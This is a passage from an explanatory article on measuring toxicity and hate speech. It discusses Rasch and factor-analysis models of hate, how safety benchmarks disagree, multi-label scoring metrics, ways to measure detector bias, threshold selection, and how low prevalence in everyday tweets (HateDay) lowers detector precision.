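| Perspective API, identity attack | 0.42 | 1.87 |
| Always predicting the average score | 0.00 | 2.06 |

The comparison favours RoBERTa because it was trained on this corpus, while Jigsaw trained Perspective API on other labels, so the result doesn't show that RoBERTa was better at detecting toxicity. Perspective's identity attack score has a name closer to the scale's, but it predicted the scale worse than Perspective's toxicity score did. One likely reason is that three of the scale's eight levels (counter-speech, support and neutral speech) aren't attacks. An identity attack detector should score both neutral and supportive comments near zero, so it wouldn't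 distinguish between them.

Predicting the ten answers first was about as accurate as predicting the score directly, and it lets a moderator see which answers raised a comment's score. These detectors are now mainly of historical interest, but the choice between predicting one score and predicting ten answers still matters for newer ones.

### What a single scale leaves out

In a Rasch model, the total of the answers determines the score, provided that the same raters answered the same questions. Every step up counts for one point, however difficult the question is. Imagine that a rater gives two comments the same answers on eight questions and differs on the other two:

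| | Respect | Violence | Points from these two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | Strongly disrespectful (4) | No (0) | 4 |
| Comment B | Disrespectful (3) | Yes (1) | 4 |

Both comments get the same score, although only B calls for violence. A moderator would probably want to see B first. B's pattern is unusual under the model, because most comments that call for violence are also strongly disrespectful, but this doesn't raise B's score. The corpus also includes the ten separate answers, so researchers can use the score to study general trends and the answer about violence to find threats.

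Counter-speech is also hard to place on a single scale because it can be negative in tone while defending a group, as in "Only an idiot would believe that about Muslims." These two features shift the score in opposite directions, so the comment may end up near the middle with neutral remarks. Kennedy and colleagues originally placed counter-speech at the opposite end of the scale from genocide, beyond supportive speech. But one of their examples, a comment arguing that Muslims pose almost no danger to Americans, scored −0.82, compared with −2.99 for a friendly comment by a bisexual person. Under the cut-offs on the dataset card, the first comment would count as neutral or ambiguous. By 2022 the team had moved counter-speech between neutral and supportive speech and dropped the "bias" level.

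The upper levels were hard to tell apart too. Average scores rose from level to level as expected, but hostility and dehumanisation had similar averages, and so did violence and genocide. Kennedy and colleagues suggest merging each pair. The researchers' examples may have been ambiguous, or these levels may differ in kind, which a scale of overall hatefulness doesn't capture well.

The model also gives each rater a single severity for all comments and questions. Someone who is strict about racism and relaxed about sexism gets a severity in between, which is wrong for both. Sachdeva and colleagues cite an analysis of this corpus in which raters were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own groups, a pattern that a single severity can't represent. Kennedy and colleagues planned to use an extension that tests whether a question or rater works differently for certain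 comments, for example whether raters find a comment less respectful just because it is in a particular dialect.

### What fit statistics can and can't show

Kennedy and colleagues used two fit statistics to compare the actual answers with the model's predictions. A value of 1 means that the answers contain as much randomness as expected. Higher values mean more randomness, and lower values mean less. *Infit* gives more weight to comments whose score is close to the question's difficulty. *Outfit* is more sensitive to surprising answers, such as when someone marks a friendly comment as a call for genocide. All the values for the ten questions were between 0.85 and 1.19, within the range of 0.7 to 1.3 that the team considered acceptable.

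These statistics are good at finding a question that doesn't belong. If one of the ten had been about spelling mistakes, its answers would have had little to do with the score, so it would have fit poorly. The statistics also help find erratic raters, because someone who clicks at random will fit poorly, while a strict rater can still fit well. This makes them a fairer filter than agreement with the majority, though they can still exclude a careful person who understands the questions in an unusual way.

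Fit statistics are much less useful for showing whether a scale has one dimension. Suppose a maths test has five questions on algebra and five on geometry. The total score describes most pupils fairly well, and every question could have an acceptable fit, even though some pupils are good at only one of the two. The fit statistics compare each question with a scale built from all ten, so they may miss a second dimension that several questions share.

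The team had also excluded raters who fit the model poorly and merged answers to improve the fit, so the good values are partly a result of these choices. This is normal in Rasch measurement, where, as Sachdeva and Boudol explain, the data should fit the model and a bad fit is a reason to re-examine the questions, raters or construct. That is a sensible way to build a measuring instrument, but it is little evidence that hate speech itself has only one dimension.

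The correlations between questions provide some independent evidence. Sachdeva and colleagues found that answers about violence and genocide correlated strongly with each other and weakly with the rest. They infer that the questions cover different parts of the same spectrum. They may be right, because a rare label can't correlate strongly with a common one. Suppose 60% of comments are insulting and 3% call for violence. Even if every violent comment is also insulting, the correlation between the two yes/no labels is only 0.14.

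A polychoric correlation adjusts for this by estimating how strongly the continuous opinions behind the answers are related. Kennedy and colleagues report values from 0.31 to 0.93, with the highest for violence and genocide (0.93) and for insult and respect (0.89). If a single Rasch scale explained all the answers, these values should be fairly similar, because in a Rasch model every question is equally closely tied to the score. The wide range suggests that some questions share something beyond general hatefulness. Violence and genocide may overlap simply by definition, since a call for genocide is also a call for violence. A better test would check which answers remain correlated after accounting for the comments' scores and the raters' severities.

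### A factor analysis with five dimensions

Factor analysis uses the correlations between questions to look for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could have produced those correlations. It doesn't assume that there is only one factor. If answers about violence tend to rise and fall together but correlate only weakly with answers about unfairness, the two sets of questions will belong to different factors.

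Kennedy and colleagues deliberately avoided this method, objecting that it treats ranked answers as equally spaced and that its results depend on the particular comments, questions and raters. Using polychoric correlations largely avoids the first problem. The second is more serious, as *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) illustrates.

Sang and Stanton collected 98 definitions of hate speech and interviewed seven researchers about how they recognise it. Ten experts then sorted the resulting themes into categories and helped write 39 statements about a post. In a survey, 170 people rated how well the statements described two social media posts, one hateful and one neutral. The answers suggested four or five factors, and Sang and Stanton chose five:

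| Factor | Example of a statement | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | The post threatens a specific group with violence | 14.8% |
| Fear of a group | The writer probably fears foreigners | 10.5% |
| Impact, insult and slander | The post tries to damage someone's reputation | 10.3% |
| Groundless accusation | The target did nothing to provoke the attack | 6.1% |
| Moral violation | The post shows a lack of respect for others | 4.8% |

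Sang and Stanton then removed statements that didn't fit well and tested the five factors again with the remaining 13. The final model matched the data closely, but this was likely because they had used the same 170 people's answers to find the factors, choose the statements and test the result. Three of the ten correlations between factors were above 0.75, which is high for dimensions meant to be separate. Sang and Stanton recognise this problem but consider it too early to merge factors because they tested only two posts.

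The study compared only two posts, so its data contain just one contrast between texts. If the hateful post is more violent, more insulting and more unfair than the neutral one, nobody can tell from that contrast whether these qualities usually occur together. Any further factors have to come from differences between the raters. For example, some people may have found the hateful post threatening but not unfair, and others the reverse. The study therefore provides some evidence that people judge hate speech by several criteria, but hardly any that hateful texts vary along five dimensions, which is the evidence a benchmark with five labels needs.

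Sang and Stanton also compared raters aged 33 or younger with older ones. The statements related to the factors in much the same way in both groups, and only the amount of unexplained variation clearly differed. Sang and Stanton conclude that older and younger people have different beliefs about violent and groundless attacks, but the difference could also mean that one group answered less consistently. The older group had only 27 people, which is too few to rely on either explanation.

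These results don't settle the disagreement between the two approaches. Kennedy and colleagues had tens of thousands of comments but used a model with one dimension, while Sang and Stanton allowed for several dimensions but had only two posts. A more informative study would run a factor analysis of the ten answers in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, using half of the comments to find the factors and the other half to test them.

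### Do harm categories stay separate across benchmarks?

Another approach is to measure the same categories with several instruments, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did when they ranked 13 language models on each type of harm in five safety benchmarks. Under a criterion that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959, rankings for the same harm in different benchmarks should agree more than rankings for different harms in the same benchmark. The full results cover ten categories:

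| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark | Criterion met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | yes |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | yes |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | yes |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | no |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | no |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | no |
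| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | no |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | no |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | no |

Only four of the ten categories met the criterion, three of them by less than 0.01. Another three narrowly failed. With 13 models, these six narrow results could easily reverse if one or two models changed places. The other three categories failed by more than 0.3, so their results are less likely to change.

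Correlations between harm categories within a benchmark ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, so a model's rank on one harm was a good guide to its rank on others. Much of what the separate categories measure may therefore be a general tendency to comply with harmful requests. The choice of models probably strengthened this pattern, because three of the 13 were "abliterated" (modified to stop refusing requests), and such models are likely to do badly in every category.

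Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that benchmarks agree more on fraud or adult content because these harms are easier to describe concretely. They read the prompts on which scoring procedures differed most and found that many involved borderline cases, such as a refusal that also explained a sensitive subject. For hate and politics, people can easily disagree about whether a text discusses an opinion or promotes it.

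These findings have only limited relevance to corpora of toxic text. The benchmarks use language models to grade replies from other language models, and the correlations compare rankings of models. A model that refuses almost everything will look safe on fraud, malware and hate alike, which links the categories for a reason that doesn't apply to comments written by people. A comment can contain a threat without an insult, even if models that assist with one usually assist with the other. Nor can the low agreement on hate show that human labels for hate are invalid. It does show that a shared category name is weak evidence of a shared construct, including in labelled corpora.

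The method would work for labelled texts. A team could take 1,000 comments and have one group of raters apply the Civil Comments schema and another group apply the Measuring Hate Speech questions. If the two measures of insult had a correlation of 0.5, while insult and identity attack had a correlation of 0.8 within Civil Comments, the insult label would depend more on the schema and its raters than on anything specific to insults. The groups need to be separate so that a rater who ticks several boxes out of anger raises the correlations within a schema but not those between schemas. The team would also have to compare the definitions first. Measuring Hate Speech asks only about insults to a group, whereas a Civil Comments rater can apply the insult label to "You clown", so part of any disagreement would come from the difference in definitions.

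## How is a detector scored against several labels?

A detector that labels several dimensions has a separate count of hits, misses and false alarms for each one. Researchers usually want one figure for the whole detector, but the common ways of calculating it can rank two detectors in opposite orders.

### Micro F1, macro F1, Hamming loss and exact match

Suppose ten comments have reference labels for two dimensions. Six comments contain an insult, and one of those six also contains a threat.

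| Comments | Reference labels | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | insult | insult | insult |
| 4–5 | insult | insult | none |
| 6 | insult, threat | insult | insult, threat |
| 7 | none | none | insult |
| 8–10 | none | none | none |

Detector A finds every insult but misses the threat. Detector B finds the threat but makes three mistakes on insults. The F1 score can be written in terms of counts,

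F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

which gives the same result as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For insults, A has an F1 of 1 and B has 8/11, or 0.73. For threats, A has 0 and B has 1.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | F1 from the counts of both labels added together | 12/13 = 0.92 | 10/13 = 0.77 |
| Macro F1 | Average of the labels' F1 scores | 0.50 | 0.86 |
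| Hamming loss (lower is better) | Share of the 20 yes/no answers that are wrong | 1/20 = 0.05 | 3/20 = 0.15 |
| Exact match | Share of comments with every label right | 9/10 = 0.90 | 7/10 = 0.70 |

A scores better on three measures and B scores better on macro F1. Micro F1 depends mostly on the common label, because there are six insults and only one threat. Macro F1 gives the threat as much weight as all six insults. A is no use to a site that needs to find threats, whatever its micro F1.

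B's result isn't as good as it looks either. A program that called every comment an insult would have an F1 of 12/16, or 0.75, for insults, slightly better than B's. One that called every comment a threat would have an F1 of only 0.18 for threats. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, point out that guessing scores well on common labels and close to zero on rare ones. They argue that macro F1 therefore gives rare labels more than equal weight, since a detector can gain much more on them.

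The gap between the two averages can be large in real corpora. *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian tweets, has seven categories for the target of a hateful tweet, and 76.45% of the hateful tweets attack a political target. A program that labelled every hateful tweet "politics" would have an F1 of 0.87 for that category and 0 for the other six, so its macro F1 would be 0.12. Its micro F1 would be 0.76 if each tweet had only one target.

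Hamming loss can also make a useless detector look good. If each text has 15 possible labels and usually only one or two apply, a detector that never flags anything gets about 90% of the labels right. *Ensemble Methods for Multi-label Classification* (2013) found that accuracy could range from about 30% to more than 70% on datasets with similar Hamming losses. Exact match has the opposite problem, because a detector that gets 14 of 15 labels right on a text scores the same as one that gets them all wrong. *BanTH* (2024), a hate speech dataset in Bangla written in Latin letters, uses macro F1, Hamming loss and exact match together.

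Opitz and Burst (2019) found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that published work uses the name "macro F1" for two different formulas. The first averages the F1 scores, as above. The second averages precision and recall separately across labels, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Suppose a detector has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 on one label, and the reverse on another. Both F1 scores are 0.18, so the first formula gives 0.18, but the second gives 0.55. The two formulas can also rank detectors differently. Opitz and Burst recommend the first, which is also the one in *Metrics and scoring*, the guide to the widely used software library scikit-learn.

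Some studies with a single yes/no label also report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" classes. It can move in the opposite direction to accuracy. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), a small model trained on human labels had an accuracy of 78.5% and a macro F1 of 59.8% on a sexism dataset. Training it on labels from language models instead raised accuracy to 82.3% but lowered macro F1 to 51.7%.

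### Mean average precision

All four measures in the example need yes/no answers. Average precision uses the detector's scores instead, so nobody has to pick a threshold. The tester sorts the texts from the highest score to the lowest, notes the precision at each text that has the label, and averages these values. If the only two threats are in first and fourth place, precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, so average precision is 0.75. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the labels' average precisions.

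A detector that ranks texts at random has an expected average precision close to the label's prevalence. An average precision of 0.3 is therefore no better than chance for a label that applies to 30% of texts, but far better than chance for one that applies to 1%. Mean average precision (mAP) averages over labels with different baselines, so it is hard to interpret without knowing each label's prevalence.

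Another measure, ranking loss, compares the labels within each text. *Multi-label classification* (2020) defines it as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect label in which the correct label does not get the higher score. Ties therefore count as mistakes, which puts prompted language models at a disadvantage when they only list the labels that apply, without scoring them. If two of 15 labels are correct and a model lists just one of them, the other ties with all 13 incorrect labels, so the ranking loss is 13/26, or 0.5.

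Using the model's internal probabilities as scores may not solve the problem. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) found that LLMs produce one label at a time and tend to suppress the others at each step. A low probability for "threat" may only mean that the model was about to write "insult".

### When only one of several correct labels was recorded

Many datasets record only one label per text, even if several apply. If a detector finds the others, its correct answers count as false alarms. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, give the example of a user who hates a neighbour and wants to harm him without getting caught. They place this in three categories: hateful or violent content, physical harm, and deception.

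Kou and colleagues relabelled three existing datasets of requests to language models, the models' replies and other online texts. Their 15 categories come from OpenAI's 2023 usage policy and include "none of the above". Toxicity here includes malware and unqualified legal advice as well as rude language. Ten raters chose every category that applied to each of 15,063 validation and test texts, and a majority vote decided the final 24,034 labels, or 1.6 per text.

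These totals show how much a single recorded label could distort a test. Imagine one detector that finds all 24,034 labels and another that finds only the one main label per text. If every text has at least one label, their micro F1 scores would be:

| Detector | Tested on one label per text | Tested on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Finds all labels | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Finds only the main label | 1.00 | 0.77 |

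The effect could be even larger. A table in the study lists only 10,000 validation and test texts. If the 24,034 labels belong to those texts, each text has 2.4 labels on average, and both values of 0.77 fall to 0.59.

Kou and colleagues' evidence from real detectors is weaker than this calculation. They say that SLDRO, a detector from *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (2024), does well with single labels but less well with full ones. That paper reported an accuracy of 78.4% on the original single-label version of one dataset, Q-A. On Kou and colleagues' full labels for Q-A, SLDRO has an mAP of 0.445, compared with 0.503 for their own detector. But accuracy and mAP are on different scales, so the difference between 78.4% and 0.445 doesn't measure a decline. Measuring one would require using the same measure on the same texts, once with single labels and once with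 full ones.

Kou and colleagues' results show that the choice of measure matters. On another of the datasets, H-X-MLL, a simple baseline had about half of SLDRO's mAP (0.087 against 0.168) but a better ranking loss (0.071 against 0.087). They also report one-error, the share of texts whose highest-scoring category is wrong. Of the 36 detectors they tested on H-X-MLL, 13 had the same one-error, 0.2894, probably because all 13 put the same common category first for every text. Their own detector had a one-error of 0.2732, so by this measure it was barely better than always putting that category first.

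A full set of labels can still include invalid ones. In one published example, raters labelled a question about whether a famous singer used to be a stripper as "adult content", but also as "illegal activity" and "hateful or violent content". Another example asks why Chinese people are more intelligent than black people, and its labels include "adult content". A detector would lose points for leaving out these doubtful labels. All 16 raters were men from the same country who had studied machine learning, and most weren't native English speakers. Kou and colleagues call the task objective and don't expect gender to matter, but they give no evidence for this.

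### Measuring detector bias

A detector can score well overall and still treat harmless comments about one group as toxic. For the Civil Comments corpus, whose raters recorded which groups a comment mentions, Borkan and colleagues proposed three versions of the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Each compares toxic and harmless comments in pairs, as the standard AUC does, but the versions differ in whether they take each kind of comment from the "subgroup" (comments that mention a certain group) or the "background" (all other comments).

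| Measure | Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | Poor at telling toxic from harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Subgroup | False alarms on comments about the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Subgroup | Background | Missed toxicity in comments about the group |

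Suppose a detector gives these scores to eight comments:

| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions gay people | 0.8, 0.95 | 0.2, 0.7 |
| Background | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.3 |

For BPSN AUC, the tester compares the toxic background comments (0.6 and 0.9) with the harmless comments about gay people (0.2 and 0.7). The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the value is 0.75. In the fourth pair, the toxic comment scores 0.6 and the harmless one 0.7, so any threshold low enough to catch the toxic comment will also flag the harmless one. The subgroup and BNSP AUCs are both 1.0, and the ordinary AUC for all eight comments is 15/16, or 0.94, so only the BPSN AUC clearly shows the problem.

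Borkan and colleagues found this pattern in Perspective API. They used 77,000 simple sentences made from templates with 50 identity terms, half of them toxic, and compared the first version of the toxicity detector with the sixth, which Jigsaw had retrained to reduce bias:

| Identity term | Subgroup AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
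| gay | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first version could easily distinguish toxic from harmless sentences when both contained the word "homosexual". But it usually scored a harmless sentence with that word higher than a toxic sentence without it. Real comments revealed more bias than the templates. The retraining helped mainly with short comments, for which Jigsaw had added the most new training data.

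An AUC shows a difference in scores only if it puts some harmless comments above toxic ones. Borkan and colleagues therefore added the average equality gap, which compares the scores of two sets of toxic comments, or of two sets of harmless ones. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means neither set tends to score higher. Version 6 had a BPSN AUC of 1.00 for the word "black" but a gap of 0.32 for harmless sentences. In about 82% of pairs (0.5 + 0.32), a harmless sentence with "black" scored higher than a harmless sentence without it. A suitable threshold could still separate toxic from harmless sentences, but a website that used a lower one would wrongly flag harmless sentences with "black" more often than those without it.

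### How biased labels can hide a biased detector

These measures are only meaningful if the reference labels are right for every group, which Borkan and colleagues acknowledge is a significant assumption. To address it, they use template sentences whose labels are clear by design and have many raters label each real comment, though adding raters doesn't help if most of them share a prejudice.

In the example with eight comments, suppose the raters wrongly label the harmless comment that scored 0.7 as toxic. The only comment in the subgroup still labelled harmless scored 0.2, so BPSN AUC rises from 0.75 to 1.0. The other two measures stay at 1.0, so the detector now looks perfect on all three, even though it still gives a harmless comment about gay people a high score.

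A fairer detector would do worse on the same labels. If it scored the mislabelled comment 0.15 and every other comment the same as before, it would be right about that comment, but its BNSP AUC would be 5/6, or 0.83. Its subgroup AUC would fall to 2/3, because the comment would now score below the one at 0.2. A developer who compared the two detectors on these metrics would probably choose the biased one.

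A detector can easily score higher by repeating raters' mistakes when the same raters label the training and test texts. Sap and colleagues' classifier, for example, may have scored higher by repeating raters' mistakes about African-American English. LGBTQ+ people in the survey for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* were more likely than others to call a comment toxic, so the same detector could also look fair against one group's labels and biased against another's.

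Civil Comments defines its subgroups by the groups a comment mentions, not by who wrote it. Tweets in African-American English needn't mention race, so testers can't use the identity labels to tell whether a detector treats the dialect as offensive. They would have to define a subgroup by dialect.

### Uncertainty for rare labels

Detector B's macro F1 of 0.86 depends on a single threat. If B had missed it, the figure would have been 0.36. Larger tests have the same problem whenever a label is rare. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for a detector that catches three quarters of the threats in a random sample:

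| Threats in the test | Threats caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.30–0.95 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.53–0.89 |
| 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.69–0.80 |

The total number of comments doesn't affect these intervals. A test with 20 threats among 100,000 comments measures recall on threats no more precisely than one with 20 threats among 1,000. In the Civil Comments data, only 1,291 comments mention heterosexual people, and about 294 of those are toxic. That is enough for a reasonable estimate of recall on overall toxicity in these comments, but probably not of recall on threats against heterosexual people.

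Macro F1 gives each dimension's F1 equal weight, however uncertain that score is. With six dimensions, a lucky result that raises the F1 for threats from 0.5 to 0.8 raises macro F1 by 0.05, which might be the whole difference between two detectors.

Repeating the training doesn't measure how much a score depends on which texts happen to be in the test. SLDRO's developers trained it three times and reported a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points around its accuracy of 78.4%. But the test had only 2,000 texts, and a different random sample of that size would typically change the accuracy by about 0.9 points. Kou and colleagues used a single random seed and reported no error bars, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.058 difference in mAP between their detector and SLDRO is due to chance.

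A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test texts. The tester draws a new sample of the same size from the test set, with replacement, and recalculates both detectors' scores on it. The tester repeats this about 1,000 times and looks at how much the difference between the two scores varies. This works badly for very rare labels. If the test set contains only three threats, about 5% of the new samples will contain none. For a sample without threats, scikit-learn by default sets F1 to 0 even if the detector correctly flags nothing.

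Testers may also want to know how certain a detector is about a particular comment. *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach* (Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry, 2025) applies conformal prediction to each label separately. This method uses labelled examples to determine which answers can be ruled out at a chosen error rate. If neither "threat" nor "no threat" can be ruled out, a moderator can check the comment. However, the standard guarantee applies only to the average error rate over all comments. If 1% of comments are threats, a method with a 5% error rate could get every threat wrong and still meet the guarantee, unless it is calibrated separately on threats and other comments.

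### Choosing and reporting thresholds

Moderators usually need a yes or no, so somebody has to choose a threshold for each dimension. Many researchers choose the threshold that gives the highest F1. Lipton and colleagues proved that this threshold is half of the highest F1 the detector can achieve, if its scores are calibrated. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 30% of comments with a score of 0.3 have the label.

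The rule follows from another way of writing the formula:

F1 = 2 × hits / (comments flagged + comments with the label)

Flagging one more comment with a score of s adds, on average, 2s to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2s exceeds the current F1, so the detector should stop flagging once scores fall below F1/2. If the best possible F1 is 0.8 for insults and 0.3 for threats, the thresholds should be 0.4 and 0.15.

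A detector that can't tell which comments fit a label gets its highest F1 on that label by flagging every comment. For example, if 1% of comments are threats and the detector gives every comment a score of 0.01, flagging them all yields an F1 of about 0.02. Lipton and colleagues warn that tuning for macro F1 can therefore produce many false alarms for the rare labels a detector can't recognise, while the average across labels hides the problem.

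The threshold also depends on the other texts in the test. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a text with a probability of 0.1. It gets the label if 0.1 is the highest probability in its batch, but not if all the others have 0.5, because the threshold is then about 1/3. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* uses the average predicted probability as its threshold, so a comment's label can also change depending on the other comments in the test.

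It makes more sense for a website to start from how bad each mistake is. If missing a threat is nine times as bad as checking a harmless comment, moderators should look at every comment with a calibrated probability of being a threat above 0.1, whatever else people post that day. A site could also start from the number of false alarms its staff can handle. With 100,000 harmless comments a day, a false positive rate of 1% means 1,000 unnecessary checks, and a rate of 0.1% means 100. Hu, Piet and colleagues, in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, found that leading detectors had low recall at low false positive rates. A detector can have a good AUC despite this, because AUC also covers thresholds that no site would use. Researchers should therefore report recall at a realistic false positive rate as well.

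Developers need to choose thresholds on separate validation texts and keep them fixed during testing. If they try 100 thresholds on the test set and keep the best, some of the improvement will be luck, especially for a label with few examples. They should also report false alarms and misses for each identity group at the chosen threshold, since Borkan and colleagues caution that their measures don't guarantee similar results at every threshold.

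A published result should include each dimension's threshold, how the team chose it, precision, recall and the number of texts that have the label. For a commercial detector, it should also include the version and test date. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) points out that the owners of services like Perspective API frequently retrain them. A comment that scored 0.6 one year might score 0.4 the next, so a detector could seem to improve or get worse at a fixed threshold of 0.5 even if the comments stayed the same.

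## Do benchmark scores predict performance on everyday text?

Most online text is harmless, so people who build corpora rarely sample at random. If 0.7% of tweets are hateful, a team that wants 5,000 hateful ones would have to label more than 700,000 random tweets. Instead, most teams search for slurs, collect comments from users with a record of abuse, or use an existing detector to preselect texts. This makes labelling affordable and provides enough examples of each kind of harm. But the scores then measure performance on a collection with far more hate than a moderator would see on an ordinary day.

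### Precision at different prevalences

Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. These are its results on two collections of 10,000 texts:

| | Half of the texts are hateful | 0.7% are hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts caught | 4,000 of 5,000 | 56 of 70 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 250 of 5,000 | 497 of 9,930 |
| Precision | 94% | 10% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.18 |

The detector has the same recall and false-positive rate in both columns. Its precision is lower in the second because harmless texts are so common that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the hateful texts. To reach 94% precision there with the same recall, it could flag only about one harmless text in 2,800.

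Anyone who knows a detector's recall (r) and false positive rate (f) can estimate its precision at another prevalence (p):

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

This assumes that r and f stay the same, which is doubtful. If a team found its texts by searching for slurs, even the harmless ones contain slurs and are unusually hard to classify. The false positive rate could well be lower on ordinary tweets about lunch or football. Recall could be lower too, because hateful tweets without any of the search terms never entered the corpus.

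### HateDay

The best way to find out is to test detectors on a random sample of everyday text. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted over 24 hours in September 2022. They removed retweets, then drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and four countries where most tweets are in English, 240,000 in total. Three trained raters labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and each tweet took the majority label.

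The share of hateful tweets averaged 0.7% and ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The Kenyan sample contained 31 hateful tweets, so the team paid for about 1,900 judgements for every hateful tweet it found there.

Tonneau and colleagues then tested Perspective API, popular open-source detectors and two small prompted language models (Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B) on HateDay, on a sample from existing academic corpora and on HateCheck's short test sentences. Average precision was 9.4% on HateDay, 40% on the academic corpora and 87.2% on HateCheck. On HateDay, no detector had a threshold at which precision and recall were both above 50%, and the best F1 was 0.47, for India.

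The labels are less certain than the raters' agreement suggests. All three raters gave the same answer for 93.4% of tweets, but raw agreement means little for such a rare label. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 540,000 tweets from the same day, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50. Of 423 hateful tweets in the follow-up, only 103 had been called hateful by all three raters, and 169 by just one. The lead author had checked every tweet that anyone flagged, so many final labels depended on one rater and one researcher.

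The measured share of hate speech also depends on the definition. HateDay counts attacks on political groups as hate speech, and these made up 66% of the hate speech it found in German. The follow-up used Twitter's policy, which doesn't protect political groups, and found that 706 of 240,000 random tweets (0.29%) were hateful. In German, the share fell from 1.0% to 0.25%. Excluding attacks on political groups would alone have reduced it to about 0.34%.

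### How much of the gap comes from prevalence?

Random ranking would give an average precision of about 0.7% on HateDay but 68.8% on the English version of HateCheck, where most of the sentences are hateful. The 87.2% score on HateCheck is therefore only about 1.3 times what chance would give, while the 9.4% score on HateDay is about 13 times.

The imaginary detector with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate can show how large this effect is. Suppose it gives every text it flags the same high score and every other text the same low one. In average precision, the 80% of hateful texts it flags count at the precision of the flagged group. The other 20% count at the prevalence, because the tester reaches them only by including every text. For HateDay, the average precision is 0.8 × 0.101 + 0.2 × 0.007, or 8%.

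| Test texts | Share hateful | Imaginary detector | Average of the real detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateDay | 0.7% | 8% | 9.4% |
| Academic corpora | 5% (assumed) | 38% | 40% |
| HateCheck | 68.8% | 92% | 87.2% |

Prevalence alone can thus produce a gap as large as the study's, though this doesn't prove that it did. The assumed 5% is close to the share of hateful texts in two widely used corpora, Davidson (5.8%) and Founta (5.0%), but the academic sample also includes many others. If 30% of the sample's texts were hateful, the imaginary detector would score 76% on it. A real score of 40% would then mean that the academic texts were harder to classify than ordinary tweets for reasons other than prevalence.

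Prevalence also complicates comparisons between countries. The table shows Perspective API's results for the seven samples whose prevalence Tonneau and colleagues state in figures:

| Sample | Share hateful | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| German | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| English | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 8.6% |
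| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1% |

The two columns have almost the same order. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that detectors do well on Indian tweets because academic corpora cover the groups that Indian users attack, especially Muslims. Across all 12 samples, detection performance correlated at 0.76 with the match between the groups that researchers study and the groups under attack, but had no significant correlation with the amount of labelled data. The explanation is plausible, but the imaginary detector, without any information about India, would also score 3.6 times as high at India's prevalence as at the English sample's, compared with a real ratio of 4.2. A correlation that controlled for prevalence would be more convincing.

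### What detectors get wrong on ordinary tweets

Besides the problem of prevalence, detectors also mistake offensive tweets for hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues looked at the 50 tweets in each sample that the best detector scored as most hateful. On average, 32.3% of these were offensive but not hateful, such as insults unrelated to the target's identity. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones among these 50.

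Detectors have long confused offensive text with hateful text, but corpora with a lot of hate understate how much this lowers precision on everyday text. HateDay has 2.5 offensive tweets for every hateful one in French and 19 in Portuguese. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hateful tweets, 10% of offensive ones and no neutral ones. Its precision would be 76% in French (0.8 correct flags for every 0.25 false ones) but only 30% in Portuguese (0.8 for every 1.9).

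Some of the neutral tweets with high scores quoted hate speech to question it. Others differed from a hateful statement by a few letters. Still others were replies that might be hateful but couldn't be judged without the rest of the conversation, so it isn't clear that the detector was wrong about them.

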